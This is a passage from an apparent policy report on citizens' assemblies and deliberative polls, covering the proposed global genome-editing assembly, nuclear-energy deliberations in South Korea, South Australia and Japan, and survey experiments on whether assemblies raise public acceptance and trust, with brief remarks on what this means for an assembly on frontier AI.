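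### The global assembly that was proposed in 2020

Both juries had links to a more ambitious plan for a global citizens' assembly on genome editing, which Dryzek, Nicol and colleagues proposed in Science in September 2020. Members from around the world would meet for a week or more, hear from experts and advocates, and deliberate in small groups and then together. They would write a report on a question such as whether there should be global principles for regulating the technology. An advisory committee drawn from different interests would check that the information was balanced. Nicol wanted the assembly to show what different communities feared and expected, not to decide whether to prohibit heritable editing worldwide.

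According to Participedia, the organisers planned to make a three-part documentary about the assembly and use public viewings to test whether the members' deliberation affected people watching it. Most deliberations include no way to study people who did not take part. The test would have helped to answer the question that the evaluations of the two national juries left open.

More than six years later, the assembly does not appear to have met or been cancelled. Involve, the charity that ran the British jury's discussions, described that jury as part of the global project and listed other national projects as confirmed or in preparation. A separate global assembly on food and climate has since met, so distance and language do not make such a body impossible. Its organisers presented 22 calls to action in London in June 2026, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Climate and food from a global perspective*.

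In 2025 the discussion of genome editing moved back to experts. The Global Observatory for Genome Editing, an academic network, held an international summit, and the organising committee afterwards published a statement in *A Reset for Bioethics* (Hunt, Kysar and colleagues). The committee wants future deliberation to cover a wider range of questions and to stop taking the science as its starting point. That criticism applies to the British jury, whose members had to assume that the science would work.

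## What happened when citizens deliberated on nuclear power and nuclear waste?

In three large deliberations on nuclear energy, governments put the question to citizens themselves and had to make a decision within months, whereas nobody had to respond to the juries on embryo editing. Japan polled citizens in 2012 on how much nuclear power to keep after the Fukushima accident. South Australia asked a jury in 2016 about importing other countries' nuclear waste, and South Korea asked a panel in 2017 whether to finish two reactors. Only the Korean panel sided with the nuclear industry, and its position went against the declared policy of the president who had consulted it.

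### South Korea: a president promises to obey

Moon Jae-in won the South Korean presidency in May 2017 after promising to stop the construction of two reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6, and to move the country away from nuclear power. The reactors were about 30% complete. In June he asked a panel of citizens to decide whether to finish them and said he would accept its decision unconditionally, as Huang, Chen and Park (2021) recount in *Democratic innovations as a party tool*. A committee of nine people with no declared position on nuclear power ran the process. Both sides of the dispute could strike names from the list of candidates for the committee before it was formed.

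*공론화위원회 발전방안 연구* ("A study on developing public deliberation committees"), a Hanyang University evaluation by 주, 이 and 박 (2019), gives the fullest account of the procedure. It draws on reports by the committee and by a separate verification committee that audited the process. Pollsters interviewed 20,006 people by telephone, trying some numbers up to 14 times and paying 5,000 won (about four US dollars) for an interview. Half the people they approached answered, more than three times the usual rate. Of those interviewed, 5,047 were willing to join the panel or had not ruled it out. The committee sorted them into 30 groups by sex, age and opinion on the reactors, and drew 500 members at random from these groups. On 16 September, 478 came to the orientation, and 471 stayed to the end.

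Because the quotas included opinion on the reactors, the panel could not start out much more opposed to them, or much more supportive, than the people interviewed. But the auditors found that people who wanted to take part still differed from those who did not in income, party and political leaning, all of which affect views on nuclear power. They concluded that the government should use the result as a reference rather than let it decide the matter directly, but Moon had already promised to follow it.

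The members had a month to learn. They received online lectures and a 70-page sourcebook. According to Participedia, the committee wrote two of the sourcebook's chapters and each side wrote one. Over a long weekend in mid-October, the members heard and questioned experts from both sides and talked in small groups. The committee surveyed them four times: by telephone before selection, at the orientation, and at the start and end of the final weekend.

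The undecided share fell from 35.8% in the first survey to 3.3% in the last. In the final choice between the two options, 59.5% wanted to finish the reactors and 40.5% wanted to stop. The committee had decided how to interpret the result only in September, without consulting either side. If the gap exceeded the margin of error (3.6 points either way), it would follow the majority. If the gap was smaller, it would weigh other evidence, such as the trend over the four surveys, because it reasoned that a different draw of 500 people might reverse a very close result. The actual gap was 19 points, so the committee did not need the other evidence.

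### How far the Korean members changed their minds

Of the 471 members, 276 held the same position in the first and last surveys. Another 23 moved from stopping construction to finishing it, and ten moved the other way. The 161 who began undecided split almost evenly, with 81 choosing to finish and 73 choosing to stop. Each person who switched sides changed the gap between the camps by two, so these movements widened it by about 34 people, to about 90. Supporters of the reactors therefore began with a clear lead, perhaps half or a little more of their final lead.

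It is less clear that learning produced the result. The auditors found that members learned a good deal and many changed their opinions, but those who learned more were no more likely to change. Political leaning did make a difference, with progressives moving in a progressive direction and conservatives in a conservative one. At the end, 96.5% of members sympathised with the arguments for their own position and 28.8% with the arguments against it. These findings weaken Fishkin's claim that such a panel shows what the public would think if better informed, at least as a description of how these members reached their view. Undecided members may have spent the month working out which side they already leaned towards. That is still useful, because a poll in which a third of respondents had to guess would have been a poor basis for the decision.

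### Who accepted the Korean result

When asked whether they would respect the result if it went against them, 93.1% of members said they would. Among those who wanted to stop construction, the losing side, the figure was 95.8%. The losing side's acceptance matters most for perceived legitimacy. But these members had spent a month in the process, and they seem to have answered before the committee announced the result, so the figure shows only how they said they would behave.

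The organised opponents of the reactors kept a similar promise. Their coalition, Citizens' Action, said it respected the members' judgment, but complained of a "tilted playing field". It argued that Koreans had heard one-sided information about nuclear power for decades, and that the state-owned nuclear company and government-funded institutes had campaigned improperly for construction. The Korean Nuclear Society (2017) and its allies, who had won, thanked the members but regretted the use of unverified data, the limits on which experts could take part, and damage to the fairness of the process.

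Both sides had come close to walking out. They fought over the sourcebook's table of contents, the format of the online lectures and the order of speakers. The opponents of construction were the first to threaten a boycott. The committee met representatives of the two sides seven times, and the auditors considered keeping both sides in the process to the end a large part of its achievement. The losers may have conceded so quickly because they had written a chapter of the evidence and questioned the other side's experts, so they could hardly claim that nobody had heard them.

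There is much less evidence about everyone else. The committee reported that acceptance in society was very high, but it based this on statements from the two camps and articles by their experts. Opinion polls published during the process showed the country almost evenly divided. The auditors also found that the committee failed to hold the public's attention in the month before the final weekend and never answered comments on its website. Probably few Koreans followed the arguments that the 471 members heard.

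The cabinet approved the restart on 24 October, four days after the committee reported. According to World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision*, Moon asked supporters of his pledge to accept the recommendation. He kept the rest of his policy because, on a broader question, 53.3% of the members wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power, while 35.5% wanted no change and 9.7% wanted more. The same day, the government announced that it would cut the number of reactors to 14 by 2038. A Carnegie Endowment commentary from the time called the combination ironic but predicted that it would help to manage the conflict and give the phase-out some legitimacy at home. The two answers are compatible, since someone can want to finish a reactor that is already being built and still want no new ones.

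Huang and colleagues think that the exercise mainly served the governing party. President Moon's office chose to ask about two reactors rather than nuclear power in general, and planned the process without consulting the anti-nuclear movement. Anti-nuclear groups asked for places for young people and for residents near reactors, but the government refused. Either result suited Moon, because a vote to stop construction would have carried out his pledge and a vote to continue would have released him from it. These are serious criticisms, but all the Korean interviews behind them were with members of environmental groups, who had just lost the vote.

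It is also hard to tell from their account how much the panel changed. The Korean panel nominally got a government to reverse its position, which none of the climate assemblies that Pfeffer's team studied did. But Moon faced an unfavourable legislature and press, and might have abandoned his expensive pledge anyway. The panel clearly did give him a way to abandon it that his own supporters accepted.

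### South Australia: the jury that said no

South Australia's government, by contrast, was interested in a nuclear waste project. The state needed jobs, and in May 2016 a royal commission (a formal public inquiry) recommended pursuing a facility to store and dispose of high-level nuclear waste from other countries. The premier, Jay Weatherill, turned to citizens' juries. The newDemocracy Foundation, which designed them, had received early advice that hardly anyone would read the commission's report and that people did not trust government agencies to judge public feedback neutrally. newDemocracy's *Nuclear Fuel Cycle Engagement* describes the aim as a "gateway decision" on whether there was broad social consent to go further.

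A first jury of about 50 people met in July and chose the issues that the state should discuss. Officials then toured 120 places, including 31 Aboriginal communities. In October and November a second jury of 328 people, several times the usual size, met for six days over three weekends and heard more than 100 witnesses. It considered under what circumstances, if any, the state could pursue the storage and disposal of foreign waste. About two-thirds of the jurors said it should not do so under any circumstances, according to a campaigner's article reposted on the activist site Linksunten.

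Weatherill set out the jury's reasons in a statement to parliament on 15 November, recorded in the Parliament of South Australia's *Nuclear Fuel Cycle Royal Commission* (2016). He said their central theme was trust. The jurors did not trust the commission's finding that the project would be profitable, the economic modelling behind it, or a government's ability to build and run such a facility. They also emphasised that Aboriginal South Australians, on whose land Britain tested atomic weapons in the 1950s, had no reason to trust the nuclear industry. Only about four of the 328 jurors were Indigenous, yet Weatherill thought the weight other jurors gave to Aboriginal views was one of the best results of the process.

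The foundation had designed the deliberation partly in response to people's distrust of the government, and that distrust then became a main reason for the verdict. Relying on it was reasonable. A waste store has to work for a very long time, so whether the operator is competent and honest bears directly on whether to build one. Members of an assembly on frontier AI could well reason the same way about a company's promise to monitor its own models, so a commissioner hoping for reassurance may not get it.

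### Complaints about witnesses, crowding and red dots

Before the verdict, opponents of the waste store were suspicious of the organisers. Jurors had each received five stickers to vote for witnesses. InDaily's *Nuclear jurors question witness selection process* (2016) reported that democracyCo, the company running the meetings, then added others, and that one juror felt "a little bit manipulated". The company's chief executive replied that she had added three to cover subjects the jurors had asked about but had not chosen anyone to explain, such as the financial modelling and the health effects of radiation. Three witnesses among more than 100 can hardly have decided the outcome, but the jurors objected that nobody had told them beforehand that the company could add witnesses.

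After the verdict, the other side complained about the process. Haydon Manning, a political scientist who had given evidence, called it chaotic and biased. InDaily's *REVEALED* (2016) reported that the official advisory board thought the scale of the process "problematic" and noted criticism of the choice of economic witnesses. The board also recorded concern that some jurors had pressured others while the minority wrote its report.

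In *Learnings from South Australia's Nuclear Fuel Cycle Jury*, Carson (2017), the foundation's research director, describes how a faction formed late in the process and wore red dots on their name tags meaning "no", showing everyone else that argument was useless. In around 30 comments, jurors mentioned feeling intimidated. Carson also blames the government's leaflets, which looked like an attempt to sell the project and gave jurors plausible evidence that the government had already decided. The first day was spent explaining how the royal commission had worked, when jurors wanted to know what the state would build. A late session then cut into the time for drafting. The government had allowed six months for the consultation, but Carson thought it needed two years. With hindsight, she would have held seven local juries of 40 to 50 people and brought them together at the end.

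Carson works for the organisation that designed the jury, so her criticisms are more persuasive than her praise. She says the jury showed that a government cannot control the outcome of such a process, and she is right that a premier who wanted automatic approval would not have chosen this process.

It is less certain that the jury spoke for the state. In a representative survey of 4,000 South Australians, 43% supported pursuing the facility and 37% opposed it. Recruiters had matched the jurors to the population on demographic traits but not on attitude to nuclear waste. The Koreans did match participants on attitude to the reactors a year later. It is therefore impossible to tell whether the gap arose because the jurors turned against the project as they learned about it or because they were more hostile than the public from the start. The faction may also have influenced the result, though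 intimidation is unlikely to account for a two-to-one majority.

### What the premier did next

Weatherill had promised to make the public's views central to his decision, but not to follow the jury. He was therefore free to weigh its verdict against the survey, and he described the two as competing messages. He raised the possibility of a referendum, with a final veto for the local Aboriginal community if the state voted yes. Until then, his government would not change policy or law, though it accepted the commission's recommendations on expanding uranium exploration and mining.

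The commission had said that the project needed support from both main parties and broad social consent. In the week after the jury reported, the opposition leader withdrew his party's support, and by mid-2017 Weatherill too was calling the plan "dead". A business leader who had favoured the project blamed both the jury and the opposition. The jury probably mattered most by making it politically easier for the opposition to withdraw, since no party wants to defend a project that two-thirds of a specially convened jury has just rejected. Keeping the status quo took no money or legislation, so this verdict was much easier to honour than the French proposals on climate.

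### Japan: a goal that lasted three months

Before the Fukushima disaster of March 2011, a close circle of officials, power companies and experts known as the "nuclear village" dominated Japanese energy policy, and public participation was only a formality, according to *Japan's 2012 National Debate on Energy and Environment Policy*. After the disaster, the government began a review from a "zero base". In June 2012 it offered the public three options for nuclear power's share of the country's electricity in 2030: 0%, 15%, or 20 to 25%, compared with 26% in 2010.

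The government collected opinions through written comments, hearings in 11 places and a deliberative poll (Japan for Sustainability, 2012). For the poll, a team led by Yasunori Sone of Keio University telephoned 6,849 voters in July. On 4 and 5 August, 285 of them met in Tokyo, where they spent three hours in groups of about 15 and three in plenary sessions with experts. The participants, about 4% of the people telephoned, had all said they were interested, and they had far less time to deliberate than the Koreans.

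Participants gave their opinions by telephone, on arrival and after the discussions. The Japan Times' *Nuclear option nixed by 50 on energy policy poll* (2012) reported that support for the zero option rose as they learned more. It reached 47%, while 16% ended in favour of the 15% option and 13% in favour of 20 to 25%, according to Eco-Business' *Japan citizens favor zero nuclear in debate over energy options*. The rest backed more than one option. Support for the highest option was the same before and after the discussions, so deliberation did not make nuclear power at its old scale more popular. The zero option was the most popular but fell short of a majority, which makes this a weaker verdict than the Korean one.

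The participants also found no authority they considered reliable on the important questions. *Nuclear energy policy and national deliberative poll*, a study of the event, calls the situation close to "anomie", a breakdown of shared norms, in which people did not trust even the nuclear specialists. Organisers usually expect expert witnesses to supply the facts and members to supply the values. This arrangement fails when members doubt all the witnesses, as many would in an assembly on AI if the best-informed witnesses worked for AI companies.

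A panel of specialists compared the poll with the written comments, the hearings and polls by the media. In September the government's Energy and Environment Council adopted a strategy that aimed for zero nuclear power in the 2030s, later than the 2030 date that participants had considered. The full cabinet did not adopt the document itself. The Democratic Party lost the general election of December 2012, and the new prime minister, Shinzo Abe, dropped the goal. In 2014 his government's energy plan called nuclear power an important source of constant supply. In 2015 it set a target of 20 to 22% nuclear power for 2030, which falls within the option that 13% of the participants had supported.

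Abe's party had won an election, so it had the right to change energy policy, and few would want 285 volunteers to bind a new parliament. But the reversal shows that a deliberative result has little protection when it leads only to a plan. The government could abandon the plan without repealing a law or requiring power companies to restore anything they had dismantled.

### Which results lasted

| | Japan, 2012 | South Australia, 2016 | South Korea, 2017 |
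|---|---|---|---|
| Members at the end | 285 | 328 | 471 |
| Question | Which of three nuclear shares in 2030? | Under what circumstances, if any, should the state take foreign waste? | Finish two reactors or stop? |
| Promise | To use the results | To make public views central | To accept the decision |
| Answer | 47% for zero | About two-thirds against | 59.5% for finishing |
| First response | Zero as a goal for the 2030s | No change for now, possible referendum | Construction resumed |
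| Later | New government dropped the goal | Premier abandoned the plan | Phase-out reversed after 2022 |

The Koreans agreed with the nuclear engineers, while the South Australians rejected the findings of a commission that had cost more than seven million Australian dollars. So companies that expect citizens to fear their technology and campaigners who expect citizens to defer to experts could both be wrong. Part of the reason for the different results may be that the Koreans were deciding about reactors on which the country had already spent a lot of money, while the South Australians were deciding about a facility that did not exist.

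Moon's promise also mattered. In *Credible Empowerment and Deliberative Participation*, Shin and Lee (2021) compared two Korean deliberations on nuclear energy and argue that the process works better when participants expect the authorities to accept the outcome. Moon's promise was easier to check than Macron's because it covered only two possible answers, so anyone could see within a week whether he had kept it. Macron's promise was also strong, but it covered proposals nobody had yet written.

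A national referendum does not guarantee the same compliance. In Taiwan's referendum of November 2018, 59.49% voted to repeal the legal deadline for ending nuclear power by 2025, almost exactly the share of the Korean panel that had voted to finish the reactors. According to Huang and colleagues, the clause lapsed three days later, but the government announced that it would still end nuclear power by 2025. It interpreted the result as removing the deadline, not as an order to keep the reactors.

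Even in South Korea, only half of the panel's advice lasted. The decision to finish the reactors became harder to reverse as construction went on, but nothing similar protected the panel's preference for less nuclear power. A conservative president elected in 2022 abandoned the phase-out, and the country's eleventh electricity plan called for two more large reactors. Most rules for frontier AI would be easy to reverse, like the phase-out, since a government can stop enforcing a testing requirement much more easily than it can dismantle a power station.

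### Later Korean deliberations

The Korean government used the method again in 2020, for spent nuclear fuel. The Wolseong plant needed more storage to avoid a shutdown, and a panel of people from the surrounding city of Gyeongju considered whether to build it. Support rose from 58.6% to 81.4% in three weeks, according to Asia Economy's *Wolseong Nuclear Plant Avoids Shutdown*. This was a larger shift than at Shin-Gori, but it settled less because people disputed who should have taken part. Anti-nuclear groups called the process hasty and invalid because it had excluded citizens of Ulsan, the neighbouring city. Jeong Jeong-hwa, who chaired the committee in charge of the spent-fuel consultations, had resigned and called them "half-hearted". The industry ministry rejected that judgment, according to Kim's *Ministry of Industry*.

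When the question of new reactors came up again, the government used opinion polls instead of convening a panel. In January 2026 the Ministry of Climate, Energy and Environment commissioned two polls, of about 1,500 people each, on the two reactors in the eleventh plan. About 70% wanted them to go ahead, according to Asia Economy's *Ministry Releases Results of Nationwide Public Opinion Survey*, and the newspaper expected the government to proceed. An official had said that the ministry would decide by February, after analysing the polls. Polls are quicker and cheaper than a month of deliberation, and with a majority that large the ministry may have seen little to gain from it. But opponents had no chance to write a chapter or question experts, which in 2017 had helped persuade the losing side to accept the result.

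## Do people who were not in the room accept the decision more readily?

The South Koreans who said they would respect a result that went against them had all spent a month studying the question, so their answers cannot show how outsiders would react to learning that the panel had helped decide against them. Surveying the public after a real assembly doesn't settle this either, because people who noticed the assembly probably follow politics more closely than those who didn't, and the two groups might have answered differently even without it.

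Survey experiments like the Irish one avoid this problem. Each respondent reads a randomly chosen account of a decision, so the groups are alike on average in age, politics and everything else. If one group rates the decision as much fairer than another, the difference must come from what they read.

### Six versions of a lost vote

The Irish experiment, which Germann and colleagues ran in the winter of 2020–21, concerned a universal basic income. The state would pay every adult €200 a week and every child €30, replace most other benefits and raise taxes to cover the cost. The researchers chose Ireland because about two-thirds of its voters had heard of the national Citizens' Assembly, so the idea of such an assembly would not seem outlandish.

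Respondents first said whether they wanted the scheme. They then read a description of citizens' assemblies and learned that one might consider the scheme before parliament or a referendum made the final decision. Each respondent then read one of six accounts of a decision that went against their preference. In a third of cases no assembly had met, in a third an assembly had agreed with the respondent and been overruled, and in a third it had disagreed with the respondent and been followed. Half of each group read that parliament had made the decision, and half that voters had made it in a referendum.

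Respondents rated the fairness of the process and their willingness to accept the result, both on scales from 0 to 10. These are the average scores, worked out from the published regression results:

| Role of the assembly | Fairness: parliament decides | Fairness: referendum decides | Acceptance: parliament decides | Acceptance: referendum decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assembly | 4.7 | 6.3 | 5.5 | 6.8 |
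| Advice overturned | 5.0 | 6.9 | 5.6 | 7.0 |
| Advice honoured | 5.9 | 6.9 | 6.3 | 7.1 |

Across decisions by parliament and by referendum, an assembly whose advice was followed raised perceived fairness by 0.96 points and acceptance by 0.58. These are moderate gains, equal to 37% and 22% of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers spread around their average. Among people who read that an assembly had taken their side but been overturned, perceived fairness rose by only 0.45 points, and the effect on acceptance (0.14) was too small to distinguish from chance. A ministry that consulted an assembly and then ignored it could therefore make the process seem a little fairer without making its decision any easier to accept.

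Germann and colleagues expected respondents to mind more when politicians overruled the assembly than when voters did, but found no reliable difference. The averages suggest that following the assembly's advice mattered mainly when parliament decided. The fairness score was 0.9 points higher when parliament followed the advice than when it did not, while in a referendum the gap almost disappeared. Only about 220 people read each version, so the pattern needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

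Referendums raised fairness by about 1.5 points and acceptance by about 1.2 on average, far more than assemblies did. People also accepted a referendum without an assembly more readily than a parliamentary vote that followed an assembly's advice. A government that cared only about acceptance would do better to hold a referendum. But referendums are poorly suited to rules for frontier AI, which are technical and change often, and the United States has no national referendums.

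The sample limits what the averages can show, because 71% of respondents wanted the basic income, compared with 55% in a representative survey. For most of them, losing therefore meant that nothing changed. People may find it easier to give up a hoped-for benefit than to obey a new restriction, and many AI rules would restrict somebody.

### The gain among people who distrust politicians

Germann and colleagues also grouped respondents by how much they trusted politicians. Those who rated their trust at 6 or more out of 10 found the process equally fair, and accepted the result equally readily, whether or not an assembly had taken part. This held even when the assembly's advice was followed. The whole gain came from people who rated their trust at 5 or less. How important respondents thought the issue was, and how strongly they felt about it, made no clear difference.

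These results are the best experimental support for using assemblies where people distrust elites. They also partly address the worry that assemblies lull people whose distrust is justified, because respondents reacted to what the authorities did with the advice as well as to the existence of an assembly. Respondents were equally likely to change their minds about the basic income in all six versions, so the people on the losing side who accepted the result more readily mostly still thought it was wrong.

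The low-trust group, however, ranged from people who despise politicians to people who gave them five out of ten. The experiment therefore doesn't show how someone who believes in a secret plot would react. Whether deliberation can correct such a belief is a separate question.

### When a government asks and then ignores the answer

Ignored advice did no harm in Ireland, but *Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (Van Dijk and Lefevere, 2022) found that it did in Belgium. In the summer of 2020, 3,102 survey respondents in Flanders ranked eight transport measures, such as better cycle lanes or railways, and then read an invented newspaper article about how the Flemish government had spent an extra €10 million. In three versions of the article, 50 citizens chosen by lot had recommended two of the measures, and the government had adopted both, one or neither. In the comparison version, the government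 had decided alone after internal discussion.

The table shows how answers differed from those in the comparison version, in points on seven-point scales.

| | Government adopted both | Government adopted neither |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the process | +0.64 | −0.64 |
| Acceptance of the decision | +0.45 | −0.53 |
| Trust in the government on transport | +0.20 | −0.26 |
| Trust in the government generally | no clear change | −0.24 |

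Asking for advice and rejecting it lowered the government's perceived fairness about as much as following the advice would have raised it. This held whether or not respondents liked the measures the government chose. A government that adopted one measure out of two was also rated 0.15 to 0.32 points lower than one that had never asked, though Van Dijk and Lefevere treat this result as exploratory. The findings were similar when the comparison government had consulted experts and interest groups.

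Two differences in design may explain why the Irish respondents were more forgiving. First, when the authorities overturned an assembly's advice in the Irish experiment, the assembly had always agreed with the respondent, who could take some comfort from that. In Belgium, the recommended measures were drawn at random, so respondents had less reason to feel that the assembly had spoken for them. Second, the Irish comparison group read that an assembly was possible and then learned that nobody had called one, which may have lowered their ratings and made an ignored assembly look better. The Belgian comparison group read nothing about an assembly, which is closer to ordinary politics. If the second explanation is right, the Belgian estimate is the better guide to what a government risks by ignoring an assembly.

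Partial adoption is the most common outcome for real assemblies. Van Dijk and Lefevere cite an OECD count of 55 mini-publics in which governments implemented all the recommendations in about 40% of cases, some in about 50%, and none in about 10%. If partial adoption lowers support, about half of those governments may have lost approval by holding a mini-public. But adopting one recommendation out of two is a harsher rejection than adopting 40 out of 44. Governments can also explain their refusals, and neither experiment tested whether a good explanation softens the reaction.

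In *Empowered minipublics for democratic renewal*, Bächtiger reports from experiments in the United States, Ireland and Finland that most citizens are very reluctant to give assemblies binding power. People apparently want officials to be free to refuse an assembly's advice, but think less of them when they do. Whoever commissions an assembly on frontier AI therefore has a reason to ask it only questions on which they could accept any of the likely answers.

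### Does the lottery itself make a difference?

The wider public may not care that organisers choose an assembly's members by lot and give them time to learn. *The right kind of participation?* (Jacobs and Kaufmann, 2021) reports a survey experiment in which authorities followed the advice they received. (This is Daan Jacobs, not the Kristof Jacobs who surveyed the Gelderland members.) People rated a decision as more legitimate when a mini-public had taken part than when no citizens had, but no more legitimate than when anyone who wished could take part. Jacobs and Kaufmann conclude that mini-publics may not be the right way to repair lost legitimacy.

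This result weakens the case for paying for a lottery to win public approval. Open participation is cheaper, but in Britain's "GM Nation?" debate it attracted people who were more hostile to GM food than the country as a whole. If the public gives both methods the same credit, its approval is poor evidence of which one represents it better. The quality of the advice has to justify the lottery's expense instead. People may still care about representation once someone draws their attention to it, since *Mini publics lack of representativeness and legitimacy beliefs* reports that even minor biases in a mini-public's membership substantially reduce the gain in legitimacy.

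An assembly might also help by changing what people want. Ársælsson, Gastil and Pfeffer tested this with a carbon tax in three American survey experiments, run between 2021 and 2024 with more than 6,000 respondents in all, and in one German experiment. Respondents rated their support for the tax, read a short message in favour of it, and rated their support again. The argument was always the same, but the researchers attributed it to a mini-public, the federal government, an environmental group or a consortium of scientists, though not every survey used every source. A control group read an unrelated text.

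In the 2021 and 2022 surveys, about 30% of the control group became less supportive of the tax after learning that it would cost a typical consumer about $50 a month. Among people who had read an endorsement, that share was about four percentage points smaller, and the share who became more supportive was about seven points larger. The endorsements worked, but the mini-public's had no consistent advantage over the others. It had a larger effect than the environmental group's in 2021, but in 2022 its standardised effect was 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the government's, 0.14 for the environmental group's and 0.16 for the scientists'.

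The 2024 version of the tax took money from rich households and gave some of it to poor ones. Endorsements now made more respondents supportive than in the control group, but also made more hostile, and only the scientists' endorsement raised average support. The researchers had wrongly predicted that a mini-public would persuade best and would reach Republicans who resisted other messengers. In 2021 and 2022, the mini-public's endorsement did less to raise Republicans' willingness to pay than Democrats'.

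Respondents rated the government as the least credible source, yet its endorsement persuaded them about as well as the mini-public's. The argument itself probably accounted for most of the effect. A regulator who wanted public support for a costly AI rule might therefore gain as much by explaining it clearly, or by having independent scientists explain it, as by convening an assembly. This does not contradict the Irish result, because an assembly may be no better than other sources at persuading people to want a policy and still make them more willing to tolerate one they oppose.

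### An assembly during a lockdown

Governments can wait for an assembly to finish its work before deciding on a basic income, but in April 2020 they had to decide quickly whether to keep people at home. That month, Muradova and Suiter (2022), in *Public compliance with difficult political decisions in times of a pandemic*, showed 2,088 people in the United States and the United Kingdom a realistic news item about an extension of the lockdown to 15 May. In one version, the government was following the recommendation of 1,000 randomly chosen citizens, who had met online for five days with medical experts and economists. In the others, it had followed a committee of politicians from the main parties, consulted anyone who wished to comment, or given no account of any advice. Respondents then rated from 0 to 10 how willing they were to comply with the lockdown for as long as it took.

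The assembly did not increase willingness, which was 0.19 points lower than in the version without advice, a difference that could easily be chance. Neither politicians nor open consultation did better. The government had followed the assembly's recommendation, which was the condition for a gain in Ireland and Belgium. But there was little room for improvement, as average willingness was already 8.4 in the United States and 9.0 in the United Kingdom. The survey also included people who supported the lockdown, so the average could have hidden a gain among those who opposed it.

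The average combined different responses from people with low and high trust in citizens' assemblies. Before reading the news item, respondents had rated how far they trusted assemblies to make informed decisions. Among those with the lowest trust, estimated willingness to comply was 7.1 after reading about an assembly and 7.9 after reading about no advice. Among those with the highest trust, it was 9.6 and 9.4. Few people gave the lowest ratings, so the 0.8-point loss there comes mostly from extending a trend line, and Muradova and Suiter urge caution about it.

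Muradova and Suiter also found that an assembly put off the people who most wanted the government to respect freedoms and consult citizens, whereas they had expected it to irritate those who wanted firm central control in a crisis. They suggest that the people it put off may want to be heard themselves and resent being led by other citizens. This is close to Lafont's objection that everyone outside an assembly is asked to defer to it.

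This result and the Irish one concern different kinds of distrust. Germann and colleagues found gains among people who distrusted politicians, while Muradova and Suiter found losses among people who distrusted assemblies. An assembly can persuade people who doubt ministers but would believe a group of strangers, but people who doubt both may see it as another trick. The polls on frontier AI measure distrust of companies and governments, so we can't use them to estimate how many Americans belong to each group.

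Muradova and Suiter suggest that people want fast, central decisions when a threat is immediate, close and likely to pass. Stopping to consult an assembly might even make the danger look less serious. They did not test this explanation, but they sensibly conclude from it that assemblies should be used to plan before a crisis or to examine afterwards what the authorities did.

If a company discovers that attackers are using its newest model to shut down hospital computers, someone has to decide within hours whether to withdraw it. This experiment gives no reason to think that citing an assembly would make the model's users more cooperative. But an assembly could have settled beforehand who may order a withdrawal, on what evidence, and how soon the order lapses unless renewed. It could also review the decision later, when people who lost access would want to know whether the danger had been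 real. The lockdown result is much weaker evidence about slower problems, such as job losses from AI, where a few months of deliberation would not look negligent.

### From a paragraph on a screen to a real assembly

All these experiments measured what people said minutes after reading a short text. Respondents gave up nothing by accepting a decision in a survey, and the experiments did not test whether the effect would last a week. Many respondents barely took in the text. In Ireland, 22% could not say afterwards whether an assembly had taken part, and 40% could not correctly recall the final decision. The main results were similar among the roughly 40% who remembered everything, so inattention probably did not cause them.

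Inattention would be a bigger problem outside a survey. Irish voters are unusual in having heard of their national assembly, and Pfeffer notes that national climate assemblies have attracted limited public attention. Suppose an assembly whose advice is honoured raises acceptance by 0.58 points among losers who know about it, as in Ireland, but only one in five losers knows about it. The average gain among all losers would be about 0.12 points on a ten-point scale, which few politicians would notice. A commissioner that wants wider acceptance therefore needs to pay to publicise the assembly's work early enough for people to follow the arguments.

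Publicity also brings opponents, as it did for South Australia's nuclear jury and the French climate convention. The invented news items in the experiments described assemblies neutrally, and nobody in them accused the organisers of choosing friendly witnesses. A voter who hears of an assembly mainly from a party that dislikes it may react differently from a respondent who reads a calm paragraph. On the other hand, months of televised debate could move people more than a few lines of text, so the experiments may also understate the effect of a prominent assembly.

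People Powered, a network that promotes public participation, summarized 66 studies in *Impacts of Citizens' Assemblies* and claims "consistent evidence" that merely learning about an assembly has benefits such as greater trust in government. The Belgian experiment supports this only weakly when the government adopts the advice, and contradicts it when the government does not. Germann and colleagues found no backlash, but warn that one might appear if authorities kept overturning assemblies' advice.

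None of these experiments involved a private commissioner, and it was always a government, a parliament or the voters who followed or refused the advice. If an AI company called an assembly on its own models, people might discount even advice that the company followed. Researchers could test this by adding two versions of the same news item, one in which a company convenes the assembly and one in which a regulator does, and varying in each whether the company then changes its plans.

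## Does deliberation reduce conspiracy belief and distrust of elites?

People can be more willing to accept a vote they lost because an assembly took part, yet still believe that the people in charge are crooked. The survey experiments measured only acceptance. The most direct test of whether deliberation changes that belief comes from Germany, where researchers compared people who had spent a day in discussion with their members of parliament (MPs) to people who had not.

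### A day with members of parliament

In 2023 and 2024 a German non-profit held 17 "constituency days" in six electoral districts, each for about 25 people. Participedia's *Hallo Bundestag* describes the procedure. Staff drew names from the population registers and wrote to the people selected. If someone did not answer, a staff member went to the door, asked what was keeping them away, and offered help such as childcare or an interpreter. Participants heard background on a national issue, talked in small groups with a facilitator, and put their ideas and questions to the MPs. They wrote no recommendations, so these were one-day mini-publics rather than citizens' assemblies in the usual sense, although the researchers call them citizens' assemblies.

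Wappenhans, Clemm von Hohenberg and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Citizens' Assemblies on Democratic Resilience*, compared 435 participants with a control group of 2,748 people drawn at random from the same districts. Taking part substantially raised participants' trust in politics, their sense that they could influence it, and their political activity. They also seemed less receptive to conspiracy theories afterwards, especially if MPs from several parties had attended, but the researchers call this evidence only "suggestive" because it isn't strong enough to rule out chance.

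Later accounts of the study have not always kept that caution. *Do Citizens’ Assemblies Really Strengthen the Resilience of Democracy?*, from the German foundation Robert Bosch Stiftung, does keep it, reporting the gain in trust as statistically certain and the result on conspiracy theories as something the data suggest. But *“Bürgerräte” and the liberal script*, the project page of SCRIPTS, the Berlin research centre behind the study, lists the fall in receptiveness to conspiracy theories as a core finding alongside the others, without that caution. Heike Klüver, one of the researchers, did the same in an interview with the Berlin University Alliance.

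The weaker result may partly reflect who took part. If, say, one participant in ten was receptive to conspiracy theories at the start, only about 44 of the 435 could become less receptive, and an experiment can reliably detect only a large effect in a group that small. By contrast, almost all participants could come to trust politicians a little more.

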